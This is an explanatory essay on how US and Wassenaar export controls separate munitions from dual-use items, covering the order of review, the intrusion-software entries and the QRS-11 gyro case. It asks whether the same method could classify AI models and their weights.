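# Munitions or dual-use: how export controls classify items, and whether the method could sort AI models

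## The two lists and what depends on them

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to another country. Governments use these controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states and armed groups. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the American system is meant to manage the risks of exporting sensitive items while allowing legitimate trade.

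States with export controls commonly keep two lists. A munitions list covers arms and military equipment. A dual-use list covers items with both civilian and military uses, which governments control because of the military ones. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. Many national lists draw on a shared pair kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. Governments keep two lists because they can treat every foreign sale of a missile as a foreign policy decision, but doing the same for machine tools would badly damage a civilian industry and send its customers to competitors abroad.

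An international agreement on artificial intelligence might put military models under one body and civilian models under another. Could a procedure like the one used to classify exports decide which body each model falls under?

### Who runs which list

In the United States, the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the rules for munitions, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The items under those rules make up the United States Munitions List (USML). Anything on the list, whether a howitzer or the drawings for one, is a "defense article". The State Department licensed $226.8 billion of privately contracted arms sales in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026).

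The other list is the Commerce Control List (CCL). It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), such as 0A501, which covers certain firearms.

The split rests on two statutes, the Arms Export Control Act for State and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for Commerce, but a country could control exports without dividing the work this way. In April 2010 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, proposed one control list and one licensing agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2019) reports that the Obama administration focused on rationalizing the two lists and made no specific proposal for the single agency. Over a long period, the government then moved less sensitive items to Commerce. According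 to GAO, the aim was to leave State with items that are inherently military or that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage.

The Defense Department reviews applications that State refers to it, and both State and Defense can review applications made to Commerce. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through an interagency process. Nuclear exports have their own regulators, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

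### Three outcomes

An exporter checks an item against the USML first, then against the CCL. A machine gun is on the USML, so the ITAR apply. A semi-automatic rifle has been on the CCL since 2020, so it has an ECCN and needs a license for some destinations and buyers. An office chair is on neither list but still falls under the EAR, and BIS designates such items "EAR99". They can go to most destinations without a license, though sanctions and bans on particular buyers and uses still apply.

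The name of the middle outcome, "dual-use", is misleading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. An office chair is not controlled just because soldiers also use it. "Dual-use" is therefore the name of a controlled category and does not mean "civilian". If any American category corresponds to "civilian", it is EAR99, which contains whatever is left after officials have listed the items that worry them.

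Not everything on the CCL is dual-use. BIS can control any item that warrants it and that no other agency controls exclusively, and the CCL includes a block of less sensitive military items known as the "600 series". An AI model placed on the CCL would therefore not necessarily be a civilian model.

Under the ITAR (Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and Definitions*), the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the rules cover it. For example, a machine gun bought for a museum is still a defense article. Commerce officials consider the buyer and the use mostly at the next step, when they decide whether a listed item needs a license.

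### What counts as an export

Sending something out of the country is an export, whether it is a crate on a ship or a file attached to an email. Both regimes also cover deemed exports, which happen inside the United States. If a laboratory in Ohio shows controlled drawings to a visiting German engineer, the law treats this as an export to Germany. The rule covers disclosure to any "foreign person", which for individuals means roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee.

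The regimes differ on which country receives a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, it is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. If an engineer was born a Chinese citizen and is now only a Canadian one, showing controlled information to her is an export to Canada under the Export Administration Regulations. Under the ITAR, it is an export to both Canada and China, and US policy bars arms exports to China.

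The information at stake also has a different name on each side:

- **Technical data**, under the ITAR, is information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. It also includes software directly related to defense articles, and certain classified information. It excludes the general scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.
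- **Technology**, under the EAR, is information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Software is a separate category. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They do not fit neatly into this scheme because they are neither a blueprint for building something else nor a program that anyone wrote by hand. But weights are a file, and if the file is a controlled item, sending it abroad is an export.

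Under both regimes, sending or storing unclassified technical information abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of a specified strength and does not intentionally store it in certain restricted countries. The ITAR exception also does not apply if the sender intentionally sends the information to a person in such a country, or sends it from one. Knowingly giving a foreign person the means to decrypt a controlled file requires the same kind of permission as giving that person the file.

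### Published information

Information that is already public generally falls outside both regimes, but the two exclusions differ on a point that matters a good deal for AI.

Under the Commerce rules, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. They can do this through a public library, an open conference or a post on a public website, and they don't need to ask the government first.

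The State Department's term is "public domain", which it defines by a list of channels. Information qualifies if the public can get it at bookstores, by unrestricted subscription, in libraries, from patent offices, or at an open conference in the United States. Information released to the general public in any other form qualifies only if the responsible government department approved the release first. Posting to a website is not a listed channel, so under the text of the rule, an engineer who uploads controlled missile drawings without approval has not put them in the public domain.

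The exclusions for research differ in a similar way. Commerce exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish, wherever they work. State exempts only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, which leaves out company laboratories.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Under the Commerce rule, publishing the weights can remove them from export control, and the 2025 US control on model weights did not cover open-weight models. The rule still requires that recipients be free to share what they download, so a developer who made them promise not to pass the weights on would not qualify. If a model were on the USML, the same upload without prior approval could be an unlicensed export of arms.

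The Commerce exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, and so do files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. BIS wrote the firearms exception for files that produce something dangerous once a user loads them into a machine, and model weights resemble those files more than they resemble a journal article. The published status of open-weight models is therefore less secure than the general rule suggests.

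### What changes when an item moves

Moving an item from one list to the other changes the regulator and a set of duties that come with it.

| | On the USML (State) | On the CCL (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Manufacturers and exporters, every year, from $3,000 | None |
| License | All destinations, unless an exemption applies | Depends on the ECCN, destination, buyer and use |
| Exemptions | Narrow; some for Canada, the UK and Australia | License exceptions, which vary by item and country |
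| US parts in foreign products | Control continues whatever their share of the value | Control usually lapses at or below 10% or 25% of the value |
| Services | Help and training for foreign persons need approval | Only specified activities, mostly tied to weapons of mass destruction |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |

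*General Policies and Processes*, in the eCFR (the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations), requires a manufacturer to register if it makes a defense article even once, and even if it never exports. *State Department Finalizes ITAR Registration Fee Increases* (Stagg, Friedman and McAllister, 2024) gives the current annual fees as $3,000 in the lowest tier, $4,000 in the next, and in the top tier a further $1,100 for each favorable determination beyond the first five. The legal status would matter more to a large AI company than the fees, and it would attach to a model on the USML even if the company sold it only in the United States.

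State requires a license for every export by default, while Commerce's requirements depend on the item, country and buyer. In July 2026, for example, the two departments issued rules moving most gun suppressors from the USML to the CCL, effective November 20. *US shifts most firearm suppressors from ITAR to EAR control* (O'Kane, 2026) notes that once the Commerce rule takes effect, suppressors made only for shotguns may be exported to NATO members and ten other partners without a license. Commerce can also cover several end users with one license, while State limits each license to one.

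The treatment of components is the main reason manufacturers abroad try to avoid ITAR parts. A defense article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into a product that is not on the USML. For parts under the EAR, Commerce applies a threshold, the *de minimis* rule. Suppose a foreign company makes a $100,000 survey drone. If the controlled American parts in it fall under the EAR and are worth $8,000, the company can generally re-export the drone anywhere without regard to the EAR. If they are worth $20,000, it can do so except to a few countries under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. If one part is a defense article worth $50, the company needs State's approval or an exemption. The threshold has exceptions, including 600-series parts bound for countries under a US arms embargo. BIS can also control some foreign products that contain no American parts, if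 the maker used specified American technology or software to produce them.

The largest difference for software may be in how the two regimes treat services. Under the ITAR, helping a foreign person to develop, modify, operate or use a defense article is a "defense service" and needs its own approval, wherever the help takes place. If a model were a defense article, an engineer would need permission to help a foreign customer adapt it, even without transferring any weights. The EAR have no general equivalent, though they do restrict what Americans may do for foreigners in specified fields, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence.

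Both statutes allow up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for criminal violations. Their maximum civil penalties differ by a factor of more than three, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* and the State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025). The 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the price data for a 2026 adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). For a big sale the difference disappears, because twice the value of the transaction will exceed both amounts and become the maximum.

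O'Kane says that moving an item to the Commerce side relaxes the compliance burden without decontrolling it. How much depends on licensing policy, which can change while the item stays on the same list, as happened with firearms on the CCL. In 2024 Commerce adopted a presumption of denial for licenses to export firearms to nongovernment buyers in 36 high-risk countries, and it cut the usual life of a firearms license from four years to one. In 2025 it returned to its earlier review policy, as Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports.

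## How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides what goes on each list

Most entries on national control lists come from lists that groups of states negotiated, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018). The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group that covers conventional arms and the civilian goods that help to make them. Its 42 members agree on the entries and then control the listed items under their own laws.

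The Arrangement succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a nonprofit that works on weapons risks, dates it to a declaration at The Hague on 19 December 1995. The members adopted the founding text in July 1996. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, counts 33 founding states. Russia was one of them. China and Israel are not members.

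The Wassenaar Arrangement takes its collective decisions by consensus, so a single state can keep an item off the lists. Members decide on each export for themselves, whereas under COCOM one member could veto another's sale. The founding text (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996) committed members to control everything on both lists. The WTO describes such collective decisions as "politically binding", which means that a government that ignores an entry breaks a political commitment but does not violate a treaty. A footnote in the lists records that Russia and Ukraine regard them as reference lists.

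An entry has no legal force in a state until that state enacts it, and states do this at different speeds. The EU's November 2025 update incorporated the Wassenaar lists of December 2024 (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025), but some delays are much longer.

### How the lists are built

The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials through electronics and computers to aerospace. Each category has the same five divisions: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Entry 4.D.1 is the first software entry under computers. The American and European numbering systems follow this pattern, so 3B501 on the EU list is production equipment for electronics.

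The Munitions List has 22 numbered entries and no categories above them. ML1 covers small arms, ML10 aircraft, ML21 software and ML22 technology.

Members mark some items on the dual-use list as Sensitive, and some of those as Very Sensitive. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) sets out the tests for each tier, which differ mainly in how advanced the military use is.

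| Tier | What qualifies | Suggested licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A major or key element of military capabilities | General licenses and exceptions are acceptable |
| Sensitive | A key element directly related to advanced conventional capabilities, whose spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's aims | General licenses and exceptions are acceptable |
| Very Sensitive | A key element essential to the most advanced conventional capabilities, with the same effect if it spreads | Case by case, with checks on the buyer and the use |

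The licensing practices are suggestions, and the compendium notes that not every member follows all of them. The tiers also affect what governments tell each other. An archived US Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, says the United States committed to sharing as much information as possible about exports of Sensitive items to non-members. The UK Government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks the items in both upper tiers so that exporters can identify them.

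### The criteria for dual-use items

To join the dual-use list, an item must be a major or key element in the development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the Munitions List. The dual-use list therefore covers things that help a country make, use or improve munitions, and members must agree on what counts as a munition before they can draw it up.

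Members then evaluate the item against four criteria, which they adopted in 1994 and amended in 2004 and 2005:

- whether the item is available from states outside the Arrangement
- whether governments can effectively control its export
- whether members can write "a clear and objective specification of the item"
- whether another export control regime, such as the one for missile technology, already covers it.

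If a Chinese company sells the same machine tool as a German one, a control costs the German company a sale and does little to stop the buyer from getting the tool. But the compendium sets no minimum standard, and members may list an item that does badly on one of the four criteria, so the criteria can inform a negotiation without settling it.

Evans (2009) argues in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that cooperation on export controls assumes governments know whom to control against, can control transfers, and can define the items. A classification procedure depends most on the last assumption.

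A good example of a clear specification is in the computer category of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Entry 4.D.1.b.1 covers software specially designed or modified for the development or production of "digital computers" with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" (APP) "exceeding 24 Weighted TeraFLOPS". The list gives the formula:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

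R is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of arithmetic operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole arrays of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A machine without vector processors that does 100 trillion such operations a second scores 30, which is over the threshold, while one that does 70 trillion scores 21, which is under it. Different engineers would get the same answer from the same data sheet.

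The specification is objective, but it measures the kind of computing that worried governments when they wrote it, which may not be the kind that matters now. Under the rules for calculating a computer's score, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers counts as having a speed of zero. Developers mostly use shorter numbers to train AI models, so a chip built only for that work could be extremely fast and add nothing to the score.

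### Munitions entries and the undefined phrase

Molnár, who heads the Arrangement's secretariat, describes the Munitions List as covering items "designed for military use". Many entries are worded that way. For example, ML21.b.5 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers software "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations". The entry sets no numerical threshold, so an official applying it has to find out what the developers intended or what someone later changed.

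The phrase "specially designed" appears in both 4.D.1 and ML21.b.5, but it applies to software for a computer whose performance anyone can calculate in the first and to software for a military purpose in the second. Another software entry, ML21.c, covers programs that let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A program that turned a commercial computer into a missile guidance unit would be a munition, although the computer was not.

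Some munitions entries need no inquiry into purpose:

- ML7 names chemical agents such as sarin.
- ML6.b covers certain off-road vehicles over 4,500 kg if their armor meets a stated ballistic standard.
- ML21.b.3 covers software for determining the effects of weapons, whoever wrote it and why.
- ML19 covers particle beam systems "capable of destruction", though it covers lasers only if someone specially designed them for certain purposes, such as destroying a target, making it abort its mission or causing permanent blindness.

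So members have been willing to define a munition by what it can do, at least where the thing has few peaceful uses.

The Arrangement does not define "specially designed". A term in its lists has a fixed meaning only where it appears in quotation marks, and "specially designed" never does. Like other undefined words, it takes its dictionary meaning. A few entries define "modified" for their own purposes. In ML17, a list of miscellaneous equipment, it means a change that gives a non-military item military capabilities equivalent to those of an item specially designed for military use, so the definition depends on the undefined phrase. For ground vehicles, a modification must involve at least one component specially designed for military use, such as bulletproof tires or a weapon mount. The software entries do not define "modified" or specify how much of a program someone must change before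 it counts.

Governments handle the term "specially designed" differently. The United States defines it at length, with a set of exclusions. The EU uses it throughout its dual-use list without defining it, so each member state's licensing office has to interpret it. *Revising export control lists* observes that companies, regulators and other states always read the lists in several ways. Two members can adopt the same wording and still disagree about whether it covers a particular bracket or program.

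Members sometimes agree on conditions that exempt a particular kind of product. Under ML10, a non-combat aircraft specially designed for military use is not controlled if it has a civil certificate, no military configuration and no specially designed military equipment on board. The exemption depends on a certificate and an inspection instead of the designer's intentions. Civil aviation authorities already issue these certificates, but most software has no comparable certifying body.

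### Intrusion software: an entry written by function

In December 2013 the members added entries for "intrusion software". They were targeting companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. Spyware has no physical properties, such as calibre or weight, that an entry could specify, so the members had to describe what it does.

The Wassenaar member states defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or other networked device. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a running program so that the program would execute instructions from outside. The definition excluded some ordinary products, such as debuggers and tools that protect copyrighted files.

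The entries covered the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. This was meant to control spyware companies' products without treating every traveler with an infected phone as an exporter.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that gets past a protective measure and makes the target run outside instructions. Companies that test their clients' defenses use software that generates and delivers such programs. A detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher who sent one to a foreign manufacturer might need a license.

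The exclusion for public information made this worse. The controls applied to a researcher who reported a flaw privately so that the manufacturer could fix it first, but not to one who published it for everyone, including attackers.

The EU put the entries into its own list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a license for every destination except Canada. It also proposed a presumption of denial for products with certain capabilities, such as using "zero-day" flaws, which the maker of the attacked software does not yet know about. BIS received more than 200 comments, many of them hostile. It never finalized the proposal, and in 2016 the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

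In December 2017 the members agreed on a revision whose wording is still in the 2022 edition. The narrower term "command and control" replaced the references to operating intrusion software and communicating with it. The members also exempted software that only delivers updates authorized by the system's owner, unless the updated software is itself controlled or is intrusion software. Most importantly, they exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls.

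BIS issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. A license exception lets companies export the covered items to most countries without applying for a license, but it sets tighter limits on government users in countries such as China and Russia.

In the revision, the members defined vulnerability disclosure by who receives the information and why, because there is often no technical difference between an attacker's program and a researcher's. The information must be sent to, or worked on with, those responsible for fixing the flaw, so the same text sent to a spyware company does not qualify. The entry had been written by function, and it became usable only after the members added the recipient and the purpose, neither of which can be determined by examining the software.

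The boundary with the Munitions List is similar. A platform for controlling intrusion software is a dual-use item under 4.D.4, but if its developers designed it for military offensive operations, it is a munition under ML21.b.5. The two products could share nearly all their code. An AI model good at finding and exploiting software flaws would be even harder to classify, because a bank's security team and a military cyber unit can use the same weights, and the developer may have designed them for neither.

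### Russia's veto and the controls outside the Arrangement

Consensus has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that Russia has used its membership of several regimes to veto new entries. Members still make routine changes. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes at their annual meeting that December. They also removed entries on some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they judged no longer had military significance. The next annual meeting is due in Vienna in December 2026.

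According to SIPRI, Russia's veto in the Arrangement has led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt some of the blocked controls on newer technologies themselves. In September 2024, for example, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some 3D printing of metals. It waived the license requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The waiver partly substitutes for a common list because it rewards governments for matching the American controls.

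The EU went further in 2025 and wrote such controls into its common list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the update in force from 15 November 2025 was the first to include items on which the regimes had not agreed. These items have numbers in a new "500 series". The University of Liège (2025) describes them as responses to risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity but which EU member states endorsed. For its legal basis, the European Commission (2025) relied on its power to add commitments that EU states have made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even where the Arrangement has not yet listed the items.

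A second round followed in 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that a regulation in force since 20 November added equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips, and expanded the entry on integrated circuits. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) says that the Commission included further commitments EU member states had accepted under the Arrangement.

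A single EU country can also put an item on its own control list, and other EU countries may then require licenses for it. The Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

These arrangements let willing states move faster, but exporters can no longer assume that the same list applies everywhere. They don't restrict suppliers in countries that stay out, either. If an AI agreement also required every member to consent to each new entry, the member with the most to lose from an entry could block it.

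### No entry for AI models

Neither Wassenaar list has an entry for AI models, and none of the changes announced after the 2025 meeting added one. Members negotiate in private, so there might be no public record of a failed proposal. The recent additions relevant to AI cover chips and the machines that make them.

The dual-use list mentions neural computers, which the explanatory note describes as devices whose hardware can adjust the connections between their parts in response to earlier data. The note refers to "weights", but it does not describe a file of numbers that ordinary chips can run.

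Before listing models, members would have to decide whether weights count as software or as technology, because weights fit the Arrangement's definitions no better than they fit the American ones. Members would also have to decide how to treat open-weight models, since the dual-use list, like the Commerce rules, excludes software and technology that anyone may freely pass on.

The selection criteria raise further doubts. China is outside the Arrangement, so a Chinese developer's model counts as foreign availability. Governments have some chance of controlling the export of weights while a company keeps them on its own servers, but almost none once someone publishes them. It is less certain that anyone can write a clear and objective specification, and the history of controls on intrusion software suggests that a description of what a model can do would also cover much legitimate work.

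A model could still be controlled without a list entry. In 2003 the members agreed to require authorization for unlisted dual-use items going to countries under certain arms embargoes, if the government tells the exporter that the items are or may be for a military end-use. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the government, which decides whether to require a license. "Military end-use" means use together with an item on the exporting country's munitions list. A general-purpose model could meet that test if it were sent to an embargoed country to help operate a listed drone, but not if it were sent to a hospital there.

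## Checking an item against the US lists in order

American exporters normally classify their own products, and they must check the lists in a fixed sequence called the order of review. The sequence starts with the most military entries and determines which entry governs when a product fits several across the two lists.

The State Department's part of the sequence is in the ITAR, and CustomsMobile's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* reproduces the Commerce Department's part. Together they run as follows:

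1. Use the item's general characteristics to find the likely USML category. There are 21, including firearms, gas turbine engines and submersible vessels.
2. Look in that category for an entry that describes the item specifically.
3. If there is none, read the category's catch-all paragraphs. These cover things by description without naming each one, usually as parts "specially designed" for a listed weapon or vehicle. The legal definition of that phrase has exclusions that release many ordinary parts.
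4. If nothing on the USML fits, turn to the CCL. Begin with the specific entries in the 600 series of less sensitive military items and in the "9x515" group, which covers spacecraft and some radiation-hardened chips.
5. Read the catch-all paragraphs in those two groups.
6. Go through the other ECCNs in the relevant part of the CCL.
7. If no entry fits, the item is EAR99.

Suppose a company makes a turbofan engine with an afterburner and 20,000 pounds of thrust. Category XIX of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers afterburning turbofans capable of at least 15,000 pounds of thrust, so the company stops at step 2 and does not need to check the Commerce Control List (CCL). If an item fits both a specific entry and a catch-all, the specific entry applies.

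The 600 series and the 9x515 group, which consist largely of items moved from the USML to Commerce's control, take precedence over the rest of the CCL. A bracket specially designed for a 600 series military aircraft therefore belongs in the 600 series, even if an entry for civil aircraft parts also describes it.

USML entries use several kinds of test. Category XIX names some engines by model, such as the T700. Category XVIII covers directed energy weapons by their effects, such as destroying a target or causing blindness. Category XVII covers every classified article that is not listed elsewhere. Some entries depend on who funded the item. Category II, for example, covers developmental guns above .50 caliber if the Defense Department funded them, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. An exporter can usually apply these tests using a data sheet or a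 contract, before finding a customer.

### Reading a classification number

The CCL has ten categories: the nine familiar from the Wassenaar dual-use list, plus a category 0 for nuclear and miscellaneous items. Each ECCN is an address within them. The number 4E091, which BIS created in 2025 for the weights of certain closed-weight AI models, breaks down like this under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*:

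| Character | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Category 4, computers |
| E | Technology, as on the Wassenaar list |
| 0 | National security, the main reason for control for numbers 000 to 099 |
| 9 | A control that the United States adopted on its own |
| 1 | A serial number |

The 9 can be read as marking a unilateral control, as it does in BIS's example of 2A290, where the second 2 stands for nuclear nonproliferation. This reading fits the absence of any Wassenaar entry for AI models. BIS also chose the letter E, which classifies weights as technology rather than software for US purposes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule that created the entry remains legally in effect, although BIS does not enforce it.

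In the 600 series, the last two digits usually match an entry on the Wassenaar Munitions List. For example, 9A610 covers military aircraft, which are ML10 on that list. Paragraph "x" of 9A610 is the catch-all for their parts.

Once exporters have an item's classification number, they look up the reasons for control in its entry and check them against a chart of countries. BIS gives a hypothetical example of an item worth $10,000 and bound for Chad, in an entry controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has a mark for Chad in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column. One mark is enough to require a license unless an exception applies. The entry's exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit, so it would not cover this one.

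### When no entry fits

The State Department can treat something as a defense article even if no USML entry describes it. eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, which is section 120.3 of the ITAR, gives three grounds:

- the item meets the criteria of a USML entry
- it provides performance capabilities equivalent to those of a defense article on the USML
- it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control under the ITAR.

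The second ground makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape an entry by building a slightly different device that does the same job. The third covers items that nobody foresaw when drafting the list. Officials applying it consider the item's function and performance, as well as other countries' controls, including those under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The policy does not define "critical" or set a threshold for it, so the third ground leaves far more to judgment than a thrust figure does.

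New defense articles that the USML does not yet list go into Category XXI until the department amends the appropriate category. The rule sets no deadline for the amendment. The Director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy decides whether to put an article in Category XXI and whether to add a catch-all control for it. Other entries may then apply too. If the Director places a new jet engine in Category XXI, for example, a paragraph in Category XIX automatically covers parts specially designed for it. The eCFR text also excludes the Director's decisions on Category XXI from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies commonly use to challenge regulators in court.

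Similarly, Commerce gives a temporary number in the "0Y521" series to items that warrant control but have no permanent place on the CCL. Officials then decide where the items belong.

The developer of an AI model that no entry describes therefore cannot assume the model will stay off the USML. The State Department could put it in Category XXI before anyone had worked out how to define its class of models.

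### Why the buyer's purpose does not settle the question

Under a note to section 120.3, an item's intended use after export does not count "by itself", so it is not enough for an exporter to object that the customer is a civilian.

An item's classification doesn't depend on the buyer's stated purpose, even though the system exists to prevent harmful military uses. The buyer may have lied, change its mind or resell the item, and the item's capabilities will remain the same. If a civilian purpose were enough to take a missile sensor off the USML, a foreign military could get one by ordering it through an airline.

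The rule also keeps classification stable. A factory might sell 800 sensors to airlines and 200 identical ones to missile makers. If use determined classification, the same sensor would have two regulators, and the factory could not know which one had jurisdiction until each order arrived. The factory could also influence the classification by how it described the sale.

The note concerns an item's use after export, not the purpose it was designed for. Design history does count, both under the "specially designed" definition and when the State Department rules on a particular product. Design purpose is easier to check than use after export because contracts, specifications and test records document it.

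The rule's drawback is that some harmless civilian sales need the same permission as arms sales. Under a similar rule, an AI model could be classified as a munition even if all its customers were civilians.

### The gyro chip in the airliner

Under section 120.11(c), a defense article stays under the ITAR inside an unlisted product, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Exporters call this the "see-through rule". DDTC's position is that a controlled component does "not lose its identity" inside a larger system, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). In practice, the whole product then needs the State Department's approval to leave the country.

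The best-known case is the QRS-11, a gyroscope on a chip that measures how fast an object is turning. It weighed two ounces and cost less than $2,000. According to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*, the technology was meant for commercial use and gained military uses later. One was in the guidance system of the Maverick missile. On July 30, 1993, the State Department determined that the chip was a defense article, although more than 80 percent of the chips reportedly went into commercial products (Gibson Dunn, 2006).

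The chip was also in a standby flight instrument used in several types of airliner. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 jets that contained it, 19 of them to China, without State Department licenses. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) reports that Boeing continued after the department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction. In the fall of 2003, President Bush had to sign a last-minute waiver before two 737s could go to China.

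The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, issued on January 7, 2004, then changed the rule so that such a sensor could leave the USML if it was an integral part of a standby instrument for civil aircraft, or if the exporter was sending it abroad solely for installation in one. State had to confirm each release in writing. It would consider whether someone could extract the sensor undamaged for a significant military use, and whether diverting even a few sensors would threaten national security.

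Commerce took over the released sensors on February 9, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004). Exporters needed a license to send a chip to a foreign instrument maker in any country except Canada, and a foreign airliner containing one stayed under the EAR however small the chip's share of the aircraft's value. State kept control of all other QRS-11 exports and of the technology for making the chips. The two departments have since revised their rules for such sensors.

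Boeing was still penalized for exports made before the change. Under a consent decree signed on March 28, 2006, it paid $15 million, out of a possible $43 million, and accepted an outside compliance officer for two years. It also acknowledged State's authority to decide which technologies are defense items. Two companies in the supply chain, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, settled for $7 million, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*.

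Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can't Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* calls it absurd to require a license for an aircraft worth $100 million or more because of a $2,000 part. Boeing executives argued similarly that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. This argument is persuasive on security, and regulators largely accepted it in the 2004 rule. It is weaker as a defense of Boeing's conduct, since the company could have asked for the rule change before it shipped the aircraft.

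The 2004 rule also helps explain the words "by itself" in the note on intended use. Exporting a chip "solely for integration" into a civil instrument is an intended use, and State gave it weight, but only for a defined product and after asking how easily someone could repurpose the chip. An inspector can at least check the physical location of a chip inside an instrument. Model weights can be copied out of a civilian product without damage, so a similar exception would be harder to justify for them.

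### Where exporters go wrong

An exporter who starts with the CCL can easily misclassify an item, because many of the list's entries are broad. In 2004, for example, entry 7A994 covered avionic equipment and parts that the CCL did not specify elsewhere. Such an exporter could have classified a loose QRS-11 chip under 7A994. That would have been wrong, because the chip was on the USML, which the exporter should have checked first.

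Other exporters check the USML but read its catch-all paragraphs too narrowly. Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment, sold software that simulated electronic warfare to test radar. The company classified it as EAR99. In April 2018 State ruled that the software was on the USML because it was "directly related" to test sets listed there. Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies* describes how that single classification led to 24 alleged violations, 15 involving China and Russia. Eight of the exports took place while State was still considering how to classify the software. Keysight settled for $6.6 million in August 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

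The law firm adds that most software under the ITAR falls under such catch-alls, and that the ITAR do not define "directly related". A software company's product can therefore be a defense article even if the company finds nothing like it on the USML.

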